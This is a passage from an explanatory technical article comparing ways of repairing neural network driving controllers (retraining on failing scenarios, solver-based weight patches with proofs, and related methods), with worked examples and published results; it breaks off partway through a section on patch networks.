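# Repairing neural network controllers in autonomous vehicles: retraining, patching and search-based repair compared

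## What counts as repairing a driving network?

Neural networks now do much of the driving in automated cars. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets from examples or by trial and error. No programmer writes down when the car should brake for a cyclist, so when it brakes too late there is no line of code to correct. Developers have to change the network's weights or add something around it until the mistake stops, which researchers call neural network repair. The controller is the network, or the part of it, whose output steers, accelerates or brakes the vehicle or plans its path.

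Vehicles already on public roads need such repairs. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a regulator's review of whether a software update by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, fixed a defect that could make its cars pass school buses with flashing red lights.

### The networks in question

Repair experiments use networks of very different sizes, and a network's size strongly affects how useful the result is for a real car.

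The smallest driving networks don't take images as input. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained two controllers for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. Each controller takes the speed and position of both cars and outputs an acceleration. One has 450 weights and the other 1,800, and both drive simulated cars in Simulink, the industry's standard modelling software. Networks this small can also control real vehicles. The controller in Oksanen (2026), *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, steers a real tractor with 253 weights.

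In 2016 Nvidia published a well-known camera-to-steering network. According to 42how's *End-to-End*, it turned images from a front-facing camera into steering commands and did not control speed or route. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, classes such designs as "action-only", meaning that they take in sensor data and output low-level actions. Faults in these networks are hard to locate. If the car drifts towards the verge, the network may be misreading the road edge in the image or turning it into the wrong steering angle, and no boundary inside the network separates the two steps.

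The largest networks plan a path. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an end-to-end planner that takes in camera images, laser-scanner (lidar) data and the car's own motion. The network builds a view of the scene from above, identifies other road users and map features, and proposes several candidate paths, each a series of positions and headings. Some planners also contain a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. *AutoE2E* (2026), which presents a planner without language, explains that vision-language designs join an image encoder to a language model and output a trace of reasoning along with the path.

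Current robotaxis and the most advanced driver-assistance systems use large networks of this last sort. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), describes a single network that takes in video from eight cameras, sound, navigation instructions and the car's own speed and steering. He puts the input at roughly two billion tokens (small units of data) for a 30-second history. The network produces two values from these for the next time step, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as taking the same approach.

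Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with three main components. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, a vision-language model handles unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate the car's path. A separate layer then checks the path. The company's vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* plays down the contrast with Tesla because Waymo also trains its components together, with error signals passing back through all of them. The division still matters somewhat for repair, because Waymo's engineers can test each component against its own job to narrow down where a fault lies, although retraining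 can shift all the components at once.

Repair methods with formal guarantees are still far from handling networks of this size. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents one such method and names scaling to systems with more variables as the most important challenge ahead. The benchmarks in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) include a pendulum and an underpowered car that must climb a hill.

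### Failures, faults and the missing label

A failure is a real or simulated run in which the vehicle breaks a stated requirement. A fault is whatever in the model causes the failure, such as badly set weights or a gap in the training data. Engineers have to infer faults from the failures they observe, and one failure is usually compatible with several faults.

Liu and colleagues, for instance, separate rare cases, which the training data do not represent, from hard cases, which a planner has not been able to learn to handle by imitating human drivers. More data of the same sort might fix the rare cases but do little for the hard ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 repair methods on image classifiers and sorted them by the fault each is meant to fix: shortcomings in the data, a poorly trained layer, or a few badly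 trained neurons. Anyone who picks a method has therefore already made a diagnosis, which may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem in the laboratory by introducing the fault themselves. Lyu and colleagues took controllers that passed every test and overwrote ten weights at random, so they knew exactly which weights were damaged, as nobody does when a car fails on the road.

Image classifiers are also easier to repair because every test picture has a correct label, so a repair program can check the network's output one picture at a time. A controller's decisions have no such labels. At 14.2 seconds into a run, for example, a range of braking levels may keep the car safe, and only what happens afterwards shows whether the chosen one did. Lyu and colleagues start from the problem that nobody can look at a single control decision and say whether it is correct, though anyone with a written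 requirement can say whether the car as a whole met it.

Imitation learning, which trains a network to match what a human driver did at each instant, does not fully supply the missing labels. The recorded action is one acceptable choice among many. The recordings also cover only the situations the human driver encountered, so once the network's own driving has taken the car somewhere else, there is no human action to compare with.

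### Judging the whole run

*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) describes the control loop with two equations. The controller π turns the present state into an action, a(t) = π(s(t)). The physics of the car and its surroundings, f, then turn the state and action into the next state, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). Each action therefore affects every later input. A repair that makes the car brake slightly earlier also changes where the car is a second later, so the network receives inputs it would never have received before the repair.

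In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs move the car and so affect what its sensors record next. An open-loop test replays recorded sensor data, so the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to "stepping into a video replay". A repaired model can do well in a replay and still fail once its outputs move the car. Closed-loop tests need a realistic simulator or a real road, and Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest of the challenges he lists for Tesla. The company trained a second network to generate the next camera images from the current ones and the chosen action. Its engineers replay old failures in that generated world to check whether a newer driving model handles them. In one of his examples, the older model drove too close to a pedestrian and the newer one steers clear.

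Judging a run automatically requires a precise statement of what the car must do. Many researchers write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time, which combines ordinary inequalities with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For cruise control, Lyu and colleagues require that throughout a run lasting from time 0 to time 50,

gap ≥ d + 1.4 × v, and v ≤ 30,

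where the gap is the distance to the car in front, v is the car's own speed and d is a fixed safety distance. With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, 1.4 × v is the distance that the car covers in 1.4 seconds.

The logic also assigns each run a number, the robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. Each inequality has a margin, the amount by which it holds. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "always" takes the smallest value over the whole run:

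score = the minimum, over all times t in the run, of min( gap(t) − (d + 1.4 × v(t)), 30 − v(t) )

Suppose d is 10, the car holds a steady speed of 20, and the gap shrinks to 35 at its smallest. The required gap is 10 + 1.4 × 20 = 38. The margin on distance is 35 − 38 = −3 and the margin on speed is 30 − 20 = 10, so the score is −3 and the run fails by three metres. If a repair widened the smallest gap to 37, the run would still fail, but its score would rise to −1. A repair program can use that improvement to tell a promising change from a useless one, whereas with only pass or fail, both would count as failures.

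The formula scores a run only by its worst moment, so a car that comes three metres too close for an instant gets the same score as one that stays that close for most of the run. It also doesn't require progress, so a car that stands still while the traffic ahead drives away satisfies it. A repair guided by this requirement alone could in principle produce a car that never moves. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by grading their planner's paths with a composite score that covers progress and comfort as well as safety, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give each part.

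### Fixing without breaking

Lu and colleagues describe a care robot that reaches its patient safely except when it starts from the kitchen. After a repair, it copes with the kitchen but now drives dangerously in the patient's bedroom. A case that the model handled before the repair and fails after it is a regression.

Repair therefore has two aims, to fix the failing cases and to keep the passing ones, and researchers rank them differently. Lu and colleagues require the new controller to provably succeed from every starting situation where a verification program had proved that the old one succeeds. Within that limit, they try to make it succeed from as many further situations as possible. Lyu and colleagues instead maximise the share of all tests that pass, which permits a repair to break one test if it fixes two. The stricter rule is easier to defend for a car, because passengers and other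 road users have come to rely on what already works.

Regressions are hard to avoid because all of a network's behaviour depends on the same weights. Further training on new cases changes weights that the old cases rely on, so earlier abilities can fade or vanish, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues warn that this can also happen to large planners when developers fine-tune them on hard cases by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding and penalising their driving.

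You and colleagues measure the two aims with two rates. The repair rate is the share of previously failing cases that the repaired model handles. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that were right before the repair and wrong after it. (Their printed formula divides the repair rate by all cases too, but their results fit only the smaller denominator: several methods reach repair rates above 20 per cent on a digit-recognition network that got just 2.1 per cent of its inputs wrong.)

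The different denominators can mislead. Take a model that handles 900 of 1,000 test cases, and a repair that fixes 40 of the 100 failures and breaks 27 cases that used to pass. The repair rate is 40 per cent and the negative flip rate 2.7 per cent, which looks like a splendid bargain. In fact the model has gained 13 cases. The general relation is

change in the share of cases handled = (share failing before × repair rate) − negative flip rate

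and it becomes less forgiving as the model gets better. If a controller fails one case in a thousand, even a repair rate of 100 per cent adds only 0.1 percentage points, and a negative flip rate of 0.1 per cent cancels the whole gain. Lyu and colleagues use yet another denominator and report broken tests as a share of those that passed before. For a damaged controller that passes only 20 tests in 100, breaking five of them comes to 25 per cent on their count and to 5 per cent as a negative flip rate.

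Repair methods differ in what they change. Retraining can change all the weights, as can fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of cases. A weight patch changes a few weights or one layer by direct calculation, sometimes with a proof that the new network meets a stated property on given inputs. Search-based repair also changes only a few weights, but it finds their new values by trying many candidates and keeping those that pass the most tests. Developers can also leave the original network unchanged and add an adapter, which is a small trainable module, or a shield, which is a separate component that checks the controller's output as the car drives and overrides it when it looks unsafe. Waymo's onboard validation layer serves as a shield.

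Some repairs change a network so much that it is debatable whether the result is still the same network. Oksanen had language models repair a trained tractor controller in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra multiplied groups of weights by chosen factors, which changed 144 of the 253 weights and set 32 to zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 threw out all the trained weights and filled their 253 places with a controller of its own design, in which only 25 weights are not zero. If only the tractor's driving matters, both are repairs. But tests of the old controller are poor evidence about one that keeps none of its weights, so an engineer would have to test the rewritten version as a new design.

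## How does retraining on failing scenarios work, and what does it fix?

The most direct way to repair a driving network is to train it further on the situations it got wrong. Developers can do this with a network of any size, without knowing which weights are at fault. But a failure only shows what the car should not have done, so developers also need an example of what it should have done, or at least a score that measures how well it drives.

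### The loop, step by step

Developers recreate a failure from the road or from simulation in a simulator. They create variants of it, find a correct response to each, and train the network on those responses together with some of its original training data. Then they let the new version drive, collect the failures that remain, and repeat the process.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this loop to repair three publicly available planners for cases where a pedestrian steps out from behind another vehicle. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive contain vision-language models with about three and two billion weights, and LAW is a camera-based planner without language. The available driving logs contained no such events, so the researchers reconstructed 140 street scenes in 3D from nuScenes, a public set of recordings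 made by sensor-equipped cars, and added a vehicle and a walking figure to them. They set the time between first sight of the pedestrian and impact, from 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, and worked backwards to when the pedestrian must set off. For example, if the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the time is set to 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian comes into view when the car's front bumper is 15 metres from the crossing point.

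A rule-based program supplied the correct driving. It slowed before reaching the vehicle that blocked the view, braked once the pedestrian had appeared and a short reaction time had passed, stopped, and moved off when the way was clear. Every scenario also had a second version with the same street and vehicle but no pedestrian. A model that also stops in this version has only learned to stop beside large vehicles.

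After each round, the researchers measured how often the model still failed at each level of difficulty and divided the next batch of scenarios among the levels in proportion to those failure rates. If four levels had failure rates of 60, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the level with the 60 per cent rate would get half of the new scenarios. With this rule, ReCogDrive reached a collision-free rate of 75.1 per cent. With equally long training on evenly or randomly spread scenarios, it stayed at about 69 per cent.

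Variants of a failure are useful only if they keep its cause. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) start from a collision found by automated testing and identify its cause, for example a conflict between another vehicle's path and the car's route. They then change the weather or the position of other road users while preserving that cause. They intend the variants as regression tests, but a team could also train on some and test on the rest. Developers can also search their existing scenarios for related cases. In *From Failures to Fixes* (2025), a language model reads the logs of failed runs, identifies recurring patterns and recommends matching scenarios from a stored collection.

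Mixing in old data guards against catastrophic forgetting. Luo and colleagues combined the generated scenes with ordinary recorded driving and, from the second round on, added some scenarios from earlier rounds. They rejected any version whose error on ordinary driving was more than 10 per cent above the original model's. After five rounds, this error had fallen by 13 per cent for AutoVLA and risen by 3 per cent for ReCogDrive.

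The last step is to let the repaired model drive. In the first five rounds, the researchers trained and graded the models on paths planned from fixed sequences of camera images. AutoVLA's collision-free rate on this measure rose from 26.1 to 57.9 per cent, but when its outputs moved the car, it hit the pedestrian twice as often as before the repair. Two rounds of training in this closed-loop setting reversed the increase.

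| Model | Closed-loop result | Before repair | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Hit the pedestrian | 35.6% | 74.9% | 12.3% |
| AutoVLA | Passed safely | 59.5% | 22.7% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Hit the pedestrian | 43.6% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| ReCogDrive | Passed safely | 15.3% | 42.9% | 85.9% |
| LAW | Hit the pedestrian | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| LAW | Passed safely | 0% | 22.7% | 42.3% |

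Before the repair, LAW had no collisions because it hardly moved. A team that measured only collisions would have concluded that the repair made LAW slightly worse.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Full retraining repeats the original training with the new cases added to the data. It suits small controllers but requires the original data, which a team adapting someone else's model may not have.

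Fine-tuning on demonstrations often changes only part of the network. For ReCogDrive, Luo's team froze the vision-language model and trained only the part that plans the path. DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method from 2011, extends the demonstrations to situations that the model's own errors lead to. Engineers let the current model drive, record what an expert would do in the situations it gets into, and add those examples to the training set. The expert is usually a program that can read the simulator's internal state.

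Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The model tries different ways of driving, a program scores each attempt against the requirement, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *OPTED* (2026) explains that this takes a lot of computation for camera-based planners because the model needs very many attempts and the simulator has to render new images at every step. Its method avoids much of the rendering by using a teacher that doesn't need images.

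The carmaker Xiaomi also uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a planner inside a learned simulator (*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, 2026). It built the training scenes from the training and validation parts of NAVSIM, a public benchmark of recorded driving, and the test scenes from the test part. Xiaomi reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios in the test scenes.

### Where the correct behaviour comes from

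Researchers have looked for automatic sources of correct driving examples for retraining, because human drivers rarely encounter the exact situations in which a network fails. Researchers also don't want to have people stage a near-collision hundreds of times.

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), Zhou, Gao and colleagues paired a neural network with a safe but slow controller. The network steered and accelerated a car in CARLA, an open driving simulator, based on the car's position, speed and heading. The safe controller used a simple physical model to predict the car's motion several steps ahead, and took over when the predicted motion breached the safety requirement. It took 0.39 seconds on average to make a decision, compared with 0.0003 seconds for the network. Since the car took a new command every 0.03 seconds, the safe controller was far too slow to run in real time, but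 its interventions could serve as training examples.

*AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) takes a simulated run in which the car gets too close to the one in front and finds the stretch where it breaks the distance requirement. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate solutions, then looks for a small change to part of the acceleration signal that makes the run safe. Typically, the change makes the car start braking earlier. The program reruns the simulation with the changed signal, repeats the search if a new breach appears, and adds the corrected run to the training data.

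Often several corrections make a run safe. The group tried three rules for choosing among them on two small cruise controllers and tested the results on 1,000 new runs. Both controllers had three hidden layers, with 10 neurons per layer in one and 30 in the other.

| Correction chosen for retraining | Safe runs, smaller controller | Safe runs, larger controller |
|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 97.4% | 84.1% |
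| The one that only just meets the requirement | 76.0% | 96.7% |
| The one closest to the original signal | 97.9% | 81.9% |
| A random safe one | 97.1% | 72.3% |

No rule improved both controllers. The smaller one originally failed in only 2.6 per cent of runs, but its share of safe runs fell by 21.4 points, which means that the repair made at least 21.4 per cent of all test runs unsafe when they had been safe before. Every correction used in the retraining had made its own run safe, so the damage came from the retraining itself. The search was also slow, taking about nine minutes for each unsafe run of the larger controller, or nearly 12 days of computing for all 1,800.

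Trial and error in simulation can also produce the demonstrations. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, tested this on the video game Super Mario Bros. and grid mazes, so their results are only indirect evidence about cars. A search program plays the game, backs up whenever it dies, and marks the points where it had to back up as dangerous. It then mutates its successful run into many different ones. If the trained network fails at a dangerous point, the researchers retrain it on successful play from nearby, gradually raising the share of these examples from zero to half so that the network's behaviour doesn't shift abruptly. On one level this brought failures in the safety tests close to zero, while 15,000 more rounds of ordinary training made the network no safer. On another level the first repair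 fixed most of the known failures but caused new ones elsewhere, leaving the network less safe overall until a second repair.

Later work on large planners mostly uses expert programs like the one that slows for hidden pedestrians, but these experts make mistakes too. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SimLingo, a camera-based vision-language planner, with a widely used CARLA expert. When they simulated following the expert's advice from the moments before a collision, roughly 30 per cent of it still led to a crash. The expert mostly reacts by braking along a fixed route, which fails when only a swerve would help. It also has data on road users outside the model's field of view, and a network can't learn to react to what its input doesn't contain. The team, which includes researchers at Volkswagen's software company Cariad, let the expert consider shifted paths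 and other speeds, kept only the plans that avoided the crash in simulation, and limited the expert's view to the model's.

In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate alternative paths in a photorealistic simulator for a similar purpose, but use them to train an adapter beside the original network.

### Counting repairs on 658 failing scenes

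Researchers usually report average scores, which don't show how many cases a repair fixed and how many it broke. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more detailed count for the ReCogDrive planner, with its vision-language model frozen.

Their test is NAVSIM. The model receives a recorded scene and outputs one path, and a program simulates the car following that path while the other traffic does not react. The score is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, it rewards progress, comfort and distance from danger. NAVSIM is a much weaker test than a closed-loop one.

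Zhang's team began with a version of the planner that had only imitated human drivers. The usual next step is group-relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning known as GRPO. For each scene the model proposes a group of paths, here 16, and each path gets an advantage:

advantage = (score of the path − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes paths with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 paths in a failing scene end in a collision, they all score zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from a scene where it most needs repair. A single total score can also reward a path that gives up safety margin for faster progress.

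Under the revised rule, an unsafe path never gets positive credit. A safe path gets positive credit only if it compares well with a reference path and no other safe path in the group is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. When every path in the group is unsafe, the model trains on a safe reference path, such as the one the human driver took.

They also gave the model several good paths per scene to imitate before reinforcement learning, and found that some good paths made poor training examples. Choosing paths by quality alone raised the average score after imitation from 86.4 to as much as 87.5 out of 100, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 86.7. When they kept only paths close to what the model already tended to produce, the score was 86.9 after imitation and 91.1 after reinforcement learning. In a final stage, they collected better paths from other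 versions of the model and moved the planner part of the way towards them, raising the average to 91.4.

The 658 scenes are those in which the imitation-only planner collided or left the drivable area in all five of its attempts. They belong to the benchmark's evaluation set, so they were used for testing and not for training. A scene counts as recovered if the new model scores above zero on its single attempt, which is a lenient standard. In one "partial repair", the car stayed on the road and hit nothing but still came dangerously close to a collision. The imitation-only planner might also pass a few of these scenes on a sixth attempt without further training, because its output varies between attempts.

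Retraining with ordinary GRPO recovered 367 of the 658 scenes (55.8 per cent), while the new method recovered 440 (66.9 per cent). The 93 repairs are scenes that the new method handled and ordinary GRPO did not, and the 20 regressions are scenes that only ordinary GRPO handled.

| Original failure | Scenes | Repairs | Regressions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the drivable area | 480 | 59 | 14 | 45 |
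| Collision | 165 | 32 | 6 | 26 |
| Both | 13 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 658 | 93 | 20 | 73 |

The original planner failed every scene in this set, so none of the 20 regressions is a case that it handled and the repair broke. Any such cases would be among the other 11,480 scored scenes, for which Zhang and colleagues give only averages. The share of all scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area rose from 94.7 to 98.0 per cent, which means the repair fixed about 400 more failures of that kind than it caused. How many it caused is unknown. The team also used the benchmark's scoring program to choose training paths and to reward the model, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that program.

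### The failing case or the whole class?

A network trained on a few failures may learn only those cases. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a car skidded out of its lane on an icy patch in a roundabout. They fine-tuned the network on the safe controller's interventions, and after five rounds it recovered from the skid on its own. When they removed the ice, the network still steered inwards at that spot, and the car briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane. The network had learned to make the correction at that place whether or not the car was skidding.

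Retraining worked better when the network trained on safe paths found by an optimiser, which kept them as close as possible to what the original network would have done. The retrained network recovered from the skid and also kept to its lane when the ice was gone.

More recent work addresses the objection by using varied scenarios and a mix of data. In the pedestrian experiment, Luo and colleagues tested the models on 20 streets they had kept out of training, so the results show that the models generalised beyond their training scenes. But this took 2,100 generated pedestrian scenarios, each with its twin, over five rounds.

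The retrained models mostly learned to slow down before the vehicle that blocks the view, as the expert does with or without a pedestrian. Extra braking once the pedestrian appeared remained rare, rising from 9.0 to 11.5 per cent of cases for AutoVLA and from 4.5 to 18.5 per cent for ReCogDrive. The repair would probably help much less when a pedestrian steps out where nothing blocks the view.

Training data for a repair has to include cases that resemble the failure but call for normal driving, as the twins do. When the team left the twins out of ReCogDrive's training, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1 to 94.4 per cent, but its progress score in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22 because it now braked almost everywhere.

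The researchers then put ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five runs, the model with open-loop training in four, and the model with closed-loop training, which had done best in simulation, in two. Five runs each are too few to rank the repaired versions, but the results don't support the ranking from the simulator.

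Tests on unfamiliar kinds of scenario are harder to pass. Zhong and colleagues trained SimLingo on CARLA's public training routes and then tested it on Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of situations unlike those in training. Its success rate rose from 55 to 66 per cent. This is evidence that the repair generalises, although it removed only about a quarter of the failures.

Badly chosen variants can make a model worse. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used closed-loop reinforcement learning to train driving agents on recorded traffic in which a program made one other car behave dangerously. The agents used simulated lidar instead of cameras. On unseen, unaltered scenes, agents trained without dangerous cars succeeded 49.8 per cent of the time. Training on scenarios from the generator GOOSE lowered this to 43.5 per cent, while scenarios from another, SEAL, raised it to 54.5 per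 cent. Selecting dangerous behaviour by its resemblance to real unsafe driving, including crashes caught on surveillance video, raised it to 55.5 per cent. Results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so only the larger differences mean much.

One repair may also interfere with another. When Luo's team retrained the pedestrian-trained models to halt at stop signs, the models' collision-free rates fell only slightly, from 57.9 to 56.9 per cent for AutoVLA and from 76.5 to 73.3 per cent for ReCogDrive. But they learned the new task less well. AutoVLA stopped correctly in 59.9 per cent of cases, compared with 89.7 per cent when the same training started from the unrepaired model.

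Repeating the retraining does not always help. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports closed-loop training of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in reconstructed real scenes. A second round of self-correction brought no clear gain over the first, and turns remained the weakest scenes. Of the final model's ten at-fault front collisions in left turns, nine were with crossing or oncoming traffic. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human driver's timing is known, the model was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. One possible cause is the rule that sets the pace of the teacher, the program the model learned from. If so, further rounds with the same teacher would only reinforce the fault.

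## Can a few weights be edited with a proof that the fault is gone?

A weight patch, usually to a single layer, can guarantee that the original failure is fixed, which retraining does not. Engineers write the requirement as a set of inequalities and give them to a solver, a program that finds the best numbers satisfying a set of conditions. If the solver finds an answer, the repaired network provably meets the requirement on the stated inputs. In some cases the solver can instead prove that no repair of the chosen layer exists.

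Researchers have tested these methods mainly on image classifiers and on networks with only a few inputs, such as those that drones use to avoid other aircraft.

### Turning a repair into inequalities

Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. In most of the networks discussed here, the neuron then replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The last layer usually skips this step and outputs the weighted sum. If a repair changes only the last layer, that layer still receives the same numbers as before. The output is then linear in the last layer's weights, so doubling a change to a weight doubles its effect.

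Suppose that a controller's last layer has two weights, w = (0.5, −0.2), and outputs an acceleration in metres per second squared:

acceleration = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the numbers from the layer before. In a failing situation h = (2, 1), so the acceleration is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The car speeds up when it should be braking, and the requirement is an acceleration of −1 or less. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes to the two weights, the requirement becomes

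0.8 + 2d₁ + d₂ ≤ −1, or 2d₁ + d₂ ≤ −1.8

Many pairs of changes satisfy this. To disturb the network as little as possible, the solver picks the pair with the smallest total size, |d₁| + |d₂|. A change to the first weight has twice the effect of the same change to the second, so the smallest repair lowers the first weight by 0.9 and leaves the second alone, which brings the acceleration to exactly −1.

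In another situation, h = (1, 0), the car correctly accelerated at 0.5 with the old weights, but the new weights make it brake at 0.4. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the acceleration in this situation to stay within 0.1 of its old value, which means that d₁ must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The smallest changes that work are then −0.1 and −1.6, with a combined size of 1.7 instead of 0.9. With these changes, the car brakes at 1 in the first situation and accelerates at 0.4 in the second.

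The extra condition protects only the situation it covers. At h = (0, 1), the first repair left the original output of −0.2 unchanged, but the second changes it to −1.8. If engineers also require this output to stay within 0.1 of its old value, neither weight can fall by more than 0.1. They can then lower the failing output by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, less than the 1.8 needed. No repair of the last layer meets all three conditions, so the engineers have to relax one or edit another layer.

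### Editing a hidden layer

Earlier layers are harder to edit because changing a weight can switch a neuron on or off, so the output no longer changes linearly with the weight. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) handles this by adding a yes-or-no variable for whether each affected neuron is on for each sample input. The solver chooses these variables along with the new weights. It must meet the requirement on the samples from the problem region while keeping the error on the original task and the largest weight change small. This is a mixed-integer quadratic program because some variables are whole numbers and the error is a sum of squares.

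The number of yes-or-no unknowns grows quickly. In one test, Majd's team used 500 samples to edit a 20-neuron layer of a network that predicts a robot arm's position, which created 10,000 such unknowns. Editing the last layer creates none, but the team found that in some cases no last-layer repair existed. They did not have this problem with hidden layers.

*Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) gives run times for this kind of repair. Editing a full layer of 64 neurons took six hours. Editing ten randomly chosen neurons took 30 minutes and came within 7 per cent of the full repair on the solver's objective. Some choices of neurons allowed no repair.

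Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the yes-or-no unknowns by running two copies of the network. The first copy keeps its old weights and determines which neurons are on. The second copy computes the output using those on-off settings, and only its weights change. For any input, these settings are now fixed, so the output is linear in the weights of any one layer, as it was for the last layer in the example. The solver finds the smallest change that works or proves that none exists.

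One test of this method used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, and 752 photographs of a kind that such classifiers often get wrong. The original network classified 18.6 per cent of them correctly. The best single-layer repair took eight and a half minutes to compute and corrected all the errors, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, from 93.6 per cent. Fine-tuning also corrected every error, but it took more than an hour and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at least 13 points. The solver found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the last.

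Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that the two-copy design can make the repaired network's output jump between almost identical inputs. Such a jump could make a car's steering jerk, though it hardly matters when labelling a photograph.

### From single inputs to whole regions

A repair that works at one input can fail at a nearby one. In the worked example, suppose that slightly different traffic moves h₁ between 1.9 and 2.1 and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. With the second repair's weights of 0.4 and −1.8, the acceleration can be as high as 0.4 × 2.1 − 1.8 × 0.9 = −0.78, which breaks the requirement. Because the output is linear, its highest value lies at a corner of the range, so four inequalities, one for each corner, cover every input in the range. Meeting them while still protecting the situation h = (1, 0) would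 mean lowering the second weight to about −2.04.

Sotoudeh and Thakur apply the same idea to whole networks. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into linear regions. Within each region, the same neurons are on and the output is a linear function of the input. Their program finds these regions inside the faulty area and imposes the requirement at every corner of each region. In practice, it can do this only for lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

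The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the most common benchmark in this field. It consists of 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The inputs are the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds, and the output is one of five advisories, such as a strong left turn or no action. These networks are closer to driving controllers than image classifiers are, because their outputs steer a vehicle.

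Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired one of these networks on ten slices through a faulty area, which had more than 150,000 corners in total. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 faulty inputs outside the slices, although no proof covered those. Only the last layer could be repaired. The requirement allowed either of two pieces of advice, but a linear program cannot express "or", so they had to choose one in advance for each corner. A car that may either brake or swerve would pose the same problem.

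Another test repaired a digit classifier along 100 lines, each running from a clear image to its foggy version through every amount of fog in between. The repaired classifier was provably correct at every point on every line. On new foggy images, its accuracy rose from 19.5 to as much as 65.5 per cent. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on those images, reaching 79.5 per cent, but gave no proof.

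Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, get past the two-dimensional limit by using approximate bounds. For a whole range of inputs, they compute a lower and an upper bound on the value of every neuron before the last layer. The solver then changes the last layer so that the requirement holds for all values within the bounds. These include combinations that no real input produces, so the repair may change more than it needs to. Before the repair, they train the earlier layers to narrow the bounds. They have used the method to make classifiers give the same answer to people who differ only in attributes such as age or gender, but have not applied it to controllers.

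### A patch for the failing region only

Editing a shared weight can change the network's output on inputs far from the failure. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network whose output is zero almost everywhere outside the failing linear region.

In one example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 must output a number between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it outputs 2.6. Throughout the linear region around this point, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The solver finds that −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ is the smallest correction that brings the whole region within the limits. Adding it lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7. A second part of the patch is a switch that equals 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it.

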